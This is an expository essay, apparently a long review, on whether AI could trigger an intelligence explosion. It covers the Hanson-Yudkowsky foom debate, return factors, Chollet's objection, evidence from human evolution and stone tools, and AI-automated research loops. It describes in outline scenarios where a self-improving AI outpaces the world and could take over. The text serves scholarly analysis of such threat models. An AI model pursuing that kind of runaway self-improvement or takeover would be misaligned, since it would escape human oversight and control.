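The strong claims conflict over what happens after the first superhuman mind. Extending Moore's law to 2099 means predicting a period that the event horizon school thinks nobody can predict. The intelligence explosion school expects much faster progress in that period than the extended curve shows, but this is also a prediction, so it conflicts with the event horizon claim too. All three schools could still agree about the years before, and an advocate of the intelligence explosion can use a smooth curve to estimate when it will start.

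The event horizon school's strong claim, that the future after superhuman intelligence is completely unpredictable, is the easiest to refute. MIRI illustrates the claim by saying that you have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it will move. That is roughly true of the moves, but an ordinary player can confidently predict that Deep Blue will win. Similarly, people may be able to predict some results of superhuman intelligence, such as faster progress, without knowing how it would achieve them.

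### A curve extended beyond its cause

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated these questions online with Robin Hanson, the economist who had proposed the growth modes. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, along with some earlier ones. "Foom" was their word for a sudden, runaway increase in an AI's abilities.

Yudkowsky objected to extending a trend past a change in what produced it. Human engineers produced Moore's law, and all the statistics come from brains whose neurons run at the same speed. If better-designed minds running a million times faster replaced the engineers, those statistics would describe a process that no longer existed. In 2008 he was willing to extend Moore's law to 2015, because people would still be designing the chips. But he thought charts like Kurzweil's had no basis for continuing the trend long after a thousand dollars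 buys more computing power than a human brain has.

World population left its earlier curve in this way after the Industrial Revolution. A change of cause means that the old rate may no longer apply, but it doesn't show that the new rate will be higher. Yudkowsky was sure it would be, and wrote that he would be "downright indignant" if a superintelligence made slower progress than human engineers. He must assume that thinking is a large part of what limits progress. In chip research, for example, researchers thinking a million times faster would have done the 43 years of work from 1971 to 2014 in 23 minutes, if thinking were all they had to do. But if just 1 percent of those 43 years had been spent on things that can't be hurried, such as building factories and testing chips, the work would still have taken at least five months.

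In June 2008, Yudkowsky explained why he thought a self-improving AI would differ from earlier inventions. Knowledge and tools accumulate, and each discovery makes others easier, but the human brain still works much as it did in the first farmers. He compared the brain to an interpreter, a program that runs other programs but doesn't let them alter it. Writing and science improve how people use their brains, but don't rebuild them. An AI that could rewrite its own code would have no such protected level, so it could use its discoveries to improve its ability to make more.

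Yudkowsky acknowledged that this argument leads only to rough conclusions. He would say that progress should speed up at some point, but not by how much. If the next big invention were a series of drugs that each added five points to people's IQ, he could believe that the economy would double about every seven years. He objected that Hanson's forecast for the next growth mode was the same whether the cause was a set of drugs or a superintelligence. Hanson replied that his forecast was an average over his uncertainty about the cause, and that different inventions could well have different effects.

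Hanson also pointed out that the ability to change oneself doesn't supply the wisdom to do it well. Yudkowsky partly agreed, since a chimpanzee that could rewrite its brain would gain nothing from it. Access to the protected level matters only if an AI understands its own design well enough to find improvements.

### Engelbart and tools that improve tools

Hanson thought feedback loops between tools were old. Tools have always helped people make better tools, and sometimes they improve each other. A more accurate lathe, for example, cuts more accurate screws, which go into a still more accurate lathe. When these loops are short and each improvement greatly helps the next, a group of tools can improve very quickly for a while. Hanson called these episodes storms. They usually end soon, and by his count at most three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy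 for a long time.

Hanson then imagined a company called UberTool that plans to use each improved tool to improve the others, keeping the results to itself until it can take over most industries. Few investors would believe such a plan, and Hanson asked why they should believe the same story about an AI project.

Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer who came closer to trying it than anyone else Hanson knew of. In 1962 Engelbart proposed a set of computer tools that would make people better at intellectual work, including the work of improving the tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of the century early and in detail, and he led a skilled team for years. But the tools did not make the team extraordinarily productive, even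 at improving tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up in a large community of people who make and use the tools. A small team can't produce them all, however good its main idea is. So he didn't think Engelbart had missed a few important ideas, and even a look at modern software would probably not have helped Engelbart much.

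Engelbart's case is good evidence against believing in a takeover merely because someone has found promising tools for building better tools. It is weaker evidence about AI, because it is one case and Engelbart's tools left the hard thinking to people. It also provides little evidence about whether computers improve one another, since engineers went on to use each generation of computers to design the next. Yudkowsky noted that the mouse did eventually take over the world. But it spread through ordinary economic growth, and no single group gained a large lead.

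### The return factor k

Yudkowsky answered in late November with an idea from nuclear physics. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The return factor $k$ is the average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to. For invention, $k$ is the average number of further improvements of similar size that one improvement triggers.

If $k$ is below 1, a first gain $g$ leads to a limited total:

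$$g(1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots) = \frac{g}{1-k}$$

Yudkowsky's example was an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do. Suppose it speeds itself up by 20 percent and uses the extra speed to look for more speedups. The total gain rises to 24 percent, then 24.8, and never passes 25. Here $g$ is 20 percent and $k$ is 0.2.

Another example was EURISKO, an AI program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It solved problems using rules of thumb, and it could revise those rules, including the ones for revising rules. It designed fleets for the war game Traveller and became champion without having played a human before. But its improvements led to too few further improvements, and it stalled even with Lenat's help. A program can therefore change itself and still have a $k$ below 1.

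Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's tools had a low $k$ partly because they helped with only a small part of the thinking. If typing and editing are a tenth of the work that Engelbart imagined, a 20 percent gain in writing is a gain of only 2 percent overall, because the computer does nothing to produce better ideas. He wrote that the mouse would have been a different matter if every click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

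The other reason was that Engelbart's team depended on technical progress made by others. Suppose a team uses 100 units of progress a year, making one itself and getting 99 from outside. If its tools make it 50 percent more productive, it makes 1.5 units, and the total rises to 100.5, a gain of only 0.5 percent. A team has to do most of the work its progress depends on to pull ahead of the world.

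Much of what Hanson had said about large communities still holds under this reply, but an AI might be able to do the community's work itself. If it can't, the same arithmetic applies to it. An AI that writes better software but still waits for other people's chips, electricity and experiments would get back only a small part of each gain. Yudkowsky's main answer to this was advanced nanotechnology, which would let an AI make its own equipment from atoms, but that is a large additional assumption.

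A $k$ above 1 doesn't guarantee a fast explosion. The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, had a $k$ of 1.0006. Its neutrons doubled every two minutes, and the team shut it down after 28 minutes. Yudkowsky attributes the slow doubling to a few neutrons that appear only after a delay. Without that delay, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same $k$. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on both $k$ and how long each round takes. Growth is exponential if both stay constant, and faster than exponential only if $k$ rises or the rounds get shorter.

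Yudkowsky used the return factor to set out three possible futures:

| Scenario | Return factor | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | Well below 1 | Each further gain in ability takes exponentially more computing |
| Combustion | Slightly above 1 | AIs add to the world economy's progress, but no single one adds more than a tiny part |
| Explosion | Far above 1 | An AI can quickly turn its discoveries into more computers, faster computers or better algorithms for itself |

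The fizzle could be severe. Suppose the return on effort is its base-10 logarithm, so that 1,000 units of effort produce 3 units of improvement. Investing those 3 units as well raises the return to only 3.001, and further rounds add almost nothing. Then even millions of copies of a mind like von Neumann's would achieve little more than one copy. The combustion is roughly Hanson's view, and could double the world economy in a month to a year. Yudkowsky argues for the explosion largely from the evolution of the human brain, which didn't seem to need exponentially more time for each advance.

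The return factor shows what the two sides disagree about, but it is much harder to apply to inventions than to neutrons, which are all alike, because someone has to judge whether two improvements are of similar size. The factor can also change as easy improvements run out or new ones become possible. A factor of 1 is also less of a dividing line than Yudkowsky suggested when he wrote that self-improvement should be either flat or a foom. With a $k$ of 0.95, one improvement leads to a total gain twenty times its own size, which could matter a great deal even though the process eventually stops.

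In 2010, Hanson also compared minds to cities. The land around New York was worth trillions of dollars because of how the city was organized, so a much better theory of cities would be worth a fortune. Yet nobody fears that a genius will discover one and take over the world, he argued, because cities work well by getting thousands of details right. He expected minds to improve in the same gradual way.

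The comparison makes it less plausible that one brilliant idea would cause a sudden leap. But gradual improvement can still be fast if each attempt is quick. A programmer can copy a program, change it and test whether it works better many times a day, which nobody can do with New York. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest for improvements that people can test only through long use in the outside world.

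### When the past is a guide

Hanson estimated a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky put the chance at more than 10 percent. A hand-coded AI is one that programmers write, rather than one made by copying a human brain into a computer. Hanson thought that copying a brain would probably succeed first.

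They agreed about much else, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and have almost unprecedented effects. Hanson's growth modes even led him to expect an economy that doubled within weeks. Most critics of the foom doubted its speed, but Hanson mainly doubted that it would happen in one place. Farming and industry had made some groups richer than others, but information about them leaked out and many groups adopted them. He expected information to leak even more in future.

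Yudkowsky distinguished three kinds of forecasting problem. Engineers can calculate the path of the first moon rocket in detail because they understand every part precisely. For a project that resembles many earlier ones, asking how long those took works better than trusting one's own optimistic plan. But for something new whose causes have changed, he thought nobody could say which earlier cases were similar, so the best one can do is think through the causes and draw rough conclusions where the evidence is lopsided. The first self-copying molecules were such a case, since nothing in the previous nine billion years would have suggested living things.

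Hanson replied that everything is new at some point, and people understand new things with concepts they learned from old ones. Whether two things are similar depends on the purpose of the comparison. A hammer resembles a mask if someone is judging how it would look on a wall, but not if they are judging how hard it is to carry. To explain a sudden rise in growth caused by expanding knowledge, he trusted the concepts of economists, which thousands of researchers had tested on other cases over decades. Yudkowsky had devised his own concepts, and hardly anyone else had tried them.

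Yudkowsky thought that anyone who uses one word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI has already assumed that the AI will behave like the others.

Hanson's projection draws on earlier changes in the cause of growth, since farming and industry each replaced whatever had driven it before. But the inventors in both cases had the same kind of brain. The only change in the kind of mind in his series is the arrival of humans, for which the growth figures are weakest. The precedents are therefore a reasonable guide if AI affects the economy as a new source of food or power did, but a poor one if the quality of the inventors matters much more than their tools. Hanson himself put the chance that the series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half.

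Hanson also tested Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the protected level matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than anything since, and the next largest increases should have come with inventions such as writing and science. Hanson found that growth had risen by similar factors with the first humans, farming and industry. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve harvests. Scientific thinking appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. He suspected that industry had needed networks of specialists, which became possible only in a larger and denser economy.

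Yudkowsky said that Hanson had read too much into the theory, and that he himself hadn't been thinking of farming as a major innovation. He thought farming mattered because it fed more people, who could then invent more, and because its surpluses eventually supported cities and specialists. Hanson asked why anyone should expect changes at the protected level to speed up growth in future if they hadn't done so in the past.

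This is Hanson's best objection, because it tests the theory against the only kind of evidence then available. Yudkowsky's answer makes the theory fit the facts better but predict less about them. The test is still not decisive, because writing and science did not change the brain, so neither shows what happens when someone does. And if growth rose because there were more inventors in closer contact, AI could have a similar effect by adding inventors, even if they were no better than people.

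### Chollet's objection

Good defined his machine by comparing it with any one person, but no single person can build a computer from scratch. François Chollet, creator of the neural network library Keras, based an objection on this in a 2017 essay that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky quoted it at length and answered it point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

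Chollet argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and other people. A gifted child raised in the jungle would achieve very little. Billions of people have built up this outside intelligence over thousands of years, and they will be the ones who create superhuman AI. A single AI could not design its own successor, any more than a single person could. Chollet concluded that the feedback loop Good described has long been running at the level of civilization. Better brains would join this loop, as earlier tools did, without changing how it works.

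*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) draws a similar distinction between an individual's intelligence and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technological artifacts. A more recent version comes from Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who argue, according to *The Intelligence Explosion*, that every earlier explosion of intelligence was social, because language, writing and law stored knowledge so that no individual had to work it out again.

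Yudkowsky replied that Chollet's reasoning would also rule out humans. Chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too, and the cleverest of them don't build rockets, but another species of ape still reached the Moon. Chollet had pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's, so the small differences between people are weak evidence about what much larger differences would do.

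His main example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in three days by playing against itself. It surpassed everything people had learned about the game over many centuries, without studying any of their games. But a Go program can play millions of games inside a computer, and the rules determine exactly who has won. An inventor of medicines or engines often has to wait for the results of physical tests. The example refutes the claim that no single system can outdo civilization at anything, but it doesn't show that one could do so in every field.

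Yudkowsky also cited a 1999 game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov played against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online with the help of four strong players. Kasparov won, which suggests that people combine their intelligence inefficiently. Scientists do rather better because they work on different problems and build on one another's results, while the crowd had to agree on one move at a time.

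Chollet's premise can be true without supporting his conclusion. If most human intelligence is in books and software, an AI that can read and run them begins with much of it, without repeating the thousands of years people spent building it. His conclusion depends on the stronger assumption that the important part can't be copied or hurried, because it consists of laboratories, factories, institutions and skills that nobody has written down.

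Much therefore depends on Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, which startled Yudkowsky. He guessed that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress fifty times as fast, even without faster computers for their experiments. If research is a fixed sequence of thinking and waiting, a fiftyfold speedup requires that thinking take up 98 percent of the time. At 90 percent, the pace would rise about tenfold, and at 50 percent it would only double. Yudkowsky expected researchers to do better than this calculation suggests by choosing smaller experiments, which is reasonable if small experiments can answer the same questions.

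Chollet added that civilization's progress has been roughly linear despite its feedback loop. Physics, for example, advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than in the fifty years before. Yudkowsky replied that a graph of world output refutes this, and he was right about output. He broadly agreed about recent science but blamed its pace on human bureaucracies, which a single AI wouldn't have. If ideas have instead become harder to find, as Bloom and his co-authors concluded, an AI would face the same difficulty, though it might be able to apply far more thinking to it.

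Yudkowsky's reply relies heavily on the comparison with chimpanzees, and on the assumption that the human lead comes mainly from better brains. If the lead comes mainly from tools and knowledge that people built up over many generations, the same comparison supports Chollet.

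## Human origins: larger brains or accumulated tools

Human evolution is the only known case in which a change in the inventors' minds may have changed the pace of technology, so both Yudkowsky and his critics cite it. The human and chimpanzee lines separated six or seven million years ago. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes the contrast between the two species as the usual evidence for expecting a sudden jump in AI.

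If better brains explain the human lead, a further improvement in minds might have an equally large effect, but if accumulated tools explain it, the effect might be much smaller. Archaeologists can date both fossil skulls and stone tools, so they can compare the two histories.

### Brain size and stone tools

The brain volumes in this table are typical values for fossil skulls. The last column gives the number of different techniques in a tool-making sequence, as Paige and Perreault (2024) counted them in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*.

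| Years ago | Toolmakers | Brain volume (cm³) | Typical stone tools | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3–1.8 million | Australopiths, earliest *Homo* | 450–650 | Sharp flakes | 2–4 |
| 1.8 million–600,000 | Mostly *Homo erectus* | 700–1,100 | Handaxes and cleavers | 4–7 |
| Since 600,000 | *Homo heidelbergensis*, Neanderthals, modern humans | 1,200–1,500 | Late handaxes, prepared cores, blades | 5–18 |

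The first known toolmakers had brains only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's, which has a volume of about 400 cm³. *Homo erectus* had brains roughly two thirds larger than those of the first toolmakers, though some of that growth went with larger bodies. The highest number of techniques rose by a similar proportion, from four to seven.

The handaxe is a stone flaked on both faces to give it a strong, sharp edge. Moore and Perston (2016), in *Experimental Insights into the Cognitive Significance of Early Stone Tools*, date the first ones to about 1.75 million years ago, and people in many regions were still making them 200,000 years ago, some 60,000 generations later. Many late handaxes are thinner and more regular than early ones, so their makers improved them. But the basic design stayed in use while brains grew by roughly half, so a larger brain evidently doesn't bring rapid invention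 by itself.

Technology has also sped up without brains getting larger. Skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco show that some people already had brains of modern size about 300,000 years ago. Brain shape kept changing until between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, so the brain's organization may have improved after its size stopped increasing. Farming, writing and industry all came after brain shape stopped changing.

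Toolmaking began before brains had grown much. In *All the hominins made tools*, the anthropologist John Hawks discusses tools from Nyayanga in Kenya that are between 2.58 and 3.03 million years old. The only hominin remains found with them are a molar and a tooth fragment. These resemble the teeth of *Paranthropus*, a small-brained relative of our genus, but they aren't enough to show who made the tools. In 2025 David Braun and colleagues reported similar tools from three layers at Namorotukunan, also in Kenya. The layers span about 300,000 years, during which toolmaking methods hardly changed despite large changes in climate.

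Tool use of some kind may be much older. *Parsimony, homology and the continuity of stone tool use* (Proffitt, Reeves and Bandini, 2026) examines the argument that humans and chimpanzees inherited tool use from a common ancestor, since one origin is a simpler explanation than two. If they did, tool use came before all the brain growth in the table.

### When tools became too complicated to invent alone

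Paige and Perreault wanted to know when cumulative culture began. Their *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years* (2023) lists 33 techniques, such as heating the stone, rotating the core, striking with a soft hammer and trimming both faces of a flake. They read published descriptions of stone tools and recorded each technique as present or absent, following written rules about what counted as evidence. Their 2024 analysis covered 62 tool-making sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *a critical boom in technology traced back*. The number of techniques in a sequence measures variety rather than effort, because a technique counts once even if the maker repeats it.

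To find out what people could manage without cumulative culture, the researchers applied the same count to the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, and to two experiments. In *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, people with no experience of working stone had to discover the techniques for themselves. In the other experiment, Moore and Perston struck flakes from stones at random. These baselines ranged from one to six techniques. According to Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), ancient stone tools stayed within that range until 1.8 million years ago and exceeded it only slightly over the next 1.2 million years. The number of techniques rose rapidly after about 600,000 years ago.

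Neanderthals, whose brains were as large as ours, also made such tools. Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* gives a range of 9 to 13 techniques for them. Some of their spear points were more complex than the blades modern humans made at about the same time.

The highest count in each period is a weak measure because it tends to rise as more tools are examined, which makes finding an unusually complex one more likely. Most sites in the dataset date from the last few thousand years, so the last period probably has the most sequences. But a larger sample should also include more very simple tools, which would tend to lower the lowest count, and that count rose from two to four and then to five. The increase in complexity is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

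The baseline may also be too high. According to *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees*, the primatologist Christophe Boesch has argued that several chimpanzee techniques, including nut-cracking and digging for honey, appear to build on older ones. If so, chimpanzees have a little cumulative culture, and human ancestors could have had some long before their tools took more than six techniques to make. These ancestors may also have accumulated skill in making ropes, nets and wooden structures, which rarely survive.

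Recent excavations support a date in roughly the same period. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank*, published in December 2025, describes tools from Jaljulia in Israel. Some toolmakers there struck one large, planned flake from a finished handaxe, combining an old tool with a newer method. The excavators interpret such handaxes as evidence of cumulative culture. They also warn that some differences between sites may come from research groups using different terms, which is a problem for any count based on published descriptions. In the same month, archaeologists reported that people at Barnham in England were making fire about 400,000 years ago, apparently by striking flint against pyrite, a mineral rare in the area.

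### A better wheel without a better theory

Cumulative culture can improve a tool even if nobody fully understands how it works. In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues published an experiment on this with students in Lille. Each student had five attempts to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. Weights close to the axle make a wheel easier to spin, and a wheel that starts with a higher centre of mass accelerates faster at first.

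The students worked in 14 chains of five, and each student after the first saw the previous student's last two settings and speeds. Afterwards they predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster, or whether there would be no difference. The average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth, nearly three quarters of the possible increase to the maximum of about 154. On the test of understanding, where guessing would give about 3.3 out of 10, the average score barely changed, from 4.60 for the first students to 4.47 for the fifth.

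In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, and their wheels improved at a similar rate. Only six of the 56 inherited theories covered both the spin and the centre of mass. Students who inherited a theory about one of these understood that one better but the other less well, probably because they tried fewer kinds of wheel.

The experiment shows that a device can improve faster than its makers' understanding, but it doesn't show that intelligence matters little. Four spokes with 12 positions each allow 20,736 settings, and each chain tried only 25. The students did well partly because they could guess where to look. They also all had modern human brains. No student made all 25 attempts alone, so the experiment doesn't show that five people in a chain do better than one person with more practice.

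The increase in speed is well established, but later versions of the experiment make the claim that understanding stayed the same much less secure. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated the task in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. The wheels again got faster, but the written theories also improved over the first four participants in each chain, and better theories went with faster wheels. Scores on the test comparing ten pairs of wheels were unrelated to either. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the test was flawed because it asked people to compare wheels when they had practised building them. An earlier version in Lyon also found that technical reasoning mattered.

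### What Tasmania lost

If people keep complex skills by copying one another, a small population may lose them. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, used Tasmania, one of Kremer's isolated regions, to explain how a society could lose useful technology.

Tasmania became an island between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By Henrich's account, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived, while people on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, nets and boomerangs. Tasmanians may never have had some of the missing items, but they did once make bone tools. At the Rocky Cape site, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from three to one 7,000 years ago to fifteen to one 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 500 years later.

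In Henrich's model, $N$ learners all try to copy the most skilled person. A typical learner falls short by an amount $\alpha$, but results vary, and a lucky few do better than the person they copied. The size of this variation is $\beta$. In each generation, average skill $\bar{z}$ changes by

$$\Delta\bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N)$$

Skill therefore improves only if $N$ is greater than $e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$. For a difficult skill, with $\alpha$ eight times $\beta$, this threshold is about 1,670 learners, so a group of 4,000 would slowly get better at it while a group of 1,000 would get worse. For an easier skill, with $\alpha$ five times $\beta$, 84 learners are enough. This difference could explain why Tasmanians improved some of their stone tools while losing more difficult ones.

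Population has a weaker effect in Henrich's model than in Kremer's. A tenfold increase in population would multiply the rate of improvement by ten in Kremer's model, but would only add a fixed amount to it in Henrich's, about $2.3\beta$ per generation.

Henrich also considered whether Tasmania's cool maritime climate had made the missing tools useless. The people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in a similar but colder climate and had nets, barbed spears and bows. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north.

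Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reject this account in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They argue that bone points are the only tools Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to produce. The maker broke a long bone and rubbed the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians continued to weave baskets and build bark canoes, which are harder to make. Henrich's model predicts that the hardest skills are lost first, so the loss of bone points but not baskets or canoes is a serious problem for his main example.

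Vaesen and colleagues also object that in real societies people often learn from their parents or copy the majority, and if they did only that, the effect of population size would disappear. They found eight studies that tested population size against other explanations, such as the risk of running out of food. Only two of the eight found that larger populations had more complex culture.

In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich and eight co-authors replied that the model works even if people copy the most skilled only some of the time, and that what matters is how many people share information, which can be far more than the population of one group. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test unless researchers measure contact between groups. Laboratory evidence is more favourable to Henrich. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental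 study*, a 2024 review, reports that larger or partly connected groups accumulate more improvements. On Tasmania, Henrich and his co-authors wrote that "little hinges on this single example" and left the discussion to a separate paper.

Tasmanians and mainland Australians had the same kind of brain, so a difference in brains can't explain why their toolkits differed. But the comparison doesn't show that a chimpanzee's brain could support either toolkit, because Tasmanians also had songs, rituals and crafts far beyond anything known in chimpanzees.

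### Would the jump happen again?

Yudkowsky infers from human evolution that modest changes to a brain can produce very large gains in ability. A human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts. *New report*, his 2013 summary of a longer paper, adds that a larger brain needs more energy, so natural selection should stop favouring growth once the benefit of extra brain is too small to justify the energy it uses. Human ancestors' brains kept growing for about two million years, so Yudkowsky concludes that additional brain must have become more useful as growth continued, presumably because of better wiring. That would be a reason to expect a high return factor $k$, at least for a while.

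Brain growth may reflect the increasing value of culture as well as improvements in the brain itself. Cutting tools gave people more meat and marrow, which made a large brain easier to feed. As knowledge accumulated, good learners also had more to learn.

Paul Christiano replied in 2018 that the jump need not recur, because it came from a change in what selection favoured. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, quotes him as writing that chimpanzee evolution "is not primarily selecting for making and using technology". Chimpanzees are bad at science partly because being better at it would hardly have helped their ancestors. The human advantage is much smaller on tasks that mattered to those ancestors, such as finding food in a forest. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every generation of systems useful, so Christiano expects useful but limited systems well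 before very powerful ones. He still expects much faster progress than most people do.

The stone tools raise a difficulty for Christiano. Human ancestors used cutting tools for more than two million years before the rapid rise in complexity, so selection had plenty of time to favour better toolmakers. He could answer that better toolmaking brought little benefit until there was a large stock of techniques to learn, but culture would then explain much of the rise.

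Christiano's argument also assumes that developers won't overlook a simple but powerful improvement. Ngo asked whether simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. One reply in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* was that such changes probably existed, since humans evolved somehow. If AI developers missed a comparable change for years before finding it, abilities could still jump, even though the developers wanted useful systems all along.

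In a conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo put more weight on culture (Ngo and Yudkowsky 2021). He had once found the comparison with human evolution fairly convincing, but he came to think that a sharp cultural shift had caused part of the human jump, and that AI training would have no equivalent. Ngo argued that humans would have developed more gradually if another intelligent species had already had a cumulative culture for them to learn from. AI systems have people to learn from, and people can do whatever the systems can't yet do. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also rejects the inference from human evolution to a jump in AI.

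One of Yudkowsky's two replies was that AI has advantages people never had. Nobody can enlarge a living brain or connect it directly to another, but developers may be able to run more and more of an AI. Ngo objected that it was hard to give a trained network more computing power while it was running. This was fair in 2021, but current models can spend much longer on hard problems and work in large teams. Yudkowsky's other reply was that complicated systems often have thresholds. Culture was one in human history, so he expects AI to have some too, though perhaps different ones. This is plausible, but it leaves open where the thresholds are and how large a jump to expect.

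The long history of the handaxe and the last 300,000 years fit Ngo's explanation better than one based on brain size alone. The best evidence for Yudkowsky's side comes from apes exposed to human culture. Starting in 1990, archaeologists taught a bonobo called Kanzi to make stone tools. He learned to strike sharp flakes and use them to cut a cord to get food, but he never controlled the stone as well as the early toolmakers had. If accumulated knowledge were enough, an ape with human teachers should have got much further.

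### When each selects for the other

Brains and culture are hard to separate because each made the other more valuable. Better tools provided richer food, which could support larger brains. Larger brains made complicated techniques easier to learn, and a larger stock of techniques gave good learners more of an advantage. According to *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, fixing a stone point to a handle is extremely difficult to learn just by watching. Once survival depended on such tools, selection would have favoured people who could teach and understand teaching. Language, which is both a mental ability and something each generation has to learn, may have evolved in the same way.

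Henrich's equation shows how a small change in brains could have had a large effect through culture. If better learning lowered $\alpha$ from eight times $\beta$ to seven, the number of learners needed to keep improving a skill would fall from about 1,670 to about 620. A group of 1,000 that had been losing the skill would start to improve it without growing. This is only an illustration, because Henrich kept mental abilities constant. But it shows how Yudkowsky could be right that a modest change in brains started the process, and Ngo could be right that culture produced most of the later gains.

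Knowing the order of events would help test this, but the dates are too sparse to establish it. The dataset has 62 tool-making sequences over 3.3 million years, an average of one every 53,000 years, and most of them are recent. Brains could have started growing faster tens of thousands of years before or after tools became more complex, and the record might look the same.

*Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's at a time when people elsewhere had large brains. The stone tools found with it are mostly simple flakes, much like those made in Africa more than a million years earlier. Its small brain may explain the simple tools, but these toolmakers also belonged to a small, isolated population, which in Henrich's model would be enough to keep their tools simple.

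## AI systems that do research: another tool age or a break

AI systems that help build their own successors may be another change in the inventors. Unlike the changes in early humans, this one is easy to date, because researchers can test each new system soon after its release. By late 2026 these systems did much of the coding in AI research but couldn't yet run the most important parts of that research alone. Even so, progress at one leading company had roughly doubled in speed.

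### The Intelligence Age and normal technology

In *The Intelligence Age*, Sam Altman (2024), the head of OpenAI, writes that technology took people from the Stone Age to the Agricultural Age and then to the Industrial Age, and that AI will bring an Intelligence Age next. He expects that within a couple of decades people will do things their grandparents would have thought were magic, and adds that "this phenomenon is not new, but it will be newly accelerated." He thinks superintelligence may be only "a few thousand days" away. If that means two to five thousand, it would arrive between 2030 and 2038.

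Altman names his ages after a material, a way of getting food, a way of making goods and a mental ability, so they share no measure that could date the next one. Much of the essay also treats AI as a tool like earlier ones. Altman expects its triumphs to come gradually and most jobs to change more slowly than people think, and he compares some of today's jobs to lamplighting, a trade that nobody misses. The comparison leaves out that superintelligence could presumably design better technology, which the electric lamps that replaced lamplighters could not do.

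The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call AI normal in the same sense as electricity and the internet, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species", and they offer their view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation for policy.

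The prediction depends on how inventions spread. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* distinguish inventing a method, such as a language model, from building products on it, such as a code editor, and from the much longer process of adopting and adapting to those products. Electricity is the standard example. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work.

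*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is sound, because the speed at which hospitals and law firms adopt AI is weak evidence of who will design the next model. The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe should also be shortest inside the companies that build AI, whose staff can use a new model before anyone else and already know how it works.

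### What a feedback loop needs

The research group Forethought has worked out how AI could speed up its own development. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, with rough estimates for each:

| Feedback loop | Work that AI has to take over | Main delay | Chance that the loop speeds up by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
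| Software | All research at AI developers | About three months to train a new model | 50% | A trillion times |
| Chip technology | All research at companies that design chips and chipmaking equipment | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% | A million times |
| Chip production | All work in building and running chip factories, including mining | Years to build a factory | 80% | 100,000 times, using energy captured on Earth |

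Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, because it happens entirely on computers and the developers can record their own work as training data. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on skills that specialists pass on to apprentices. Chip production also needs capable robots, which have improved relatively slowly.

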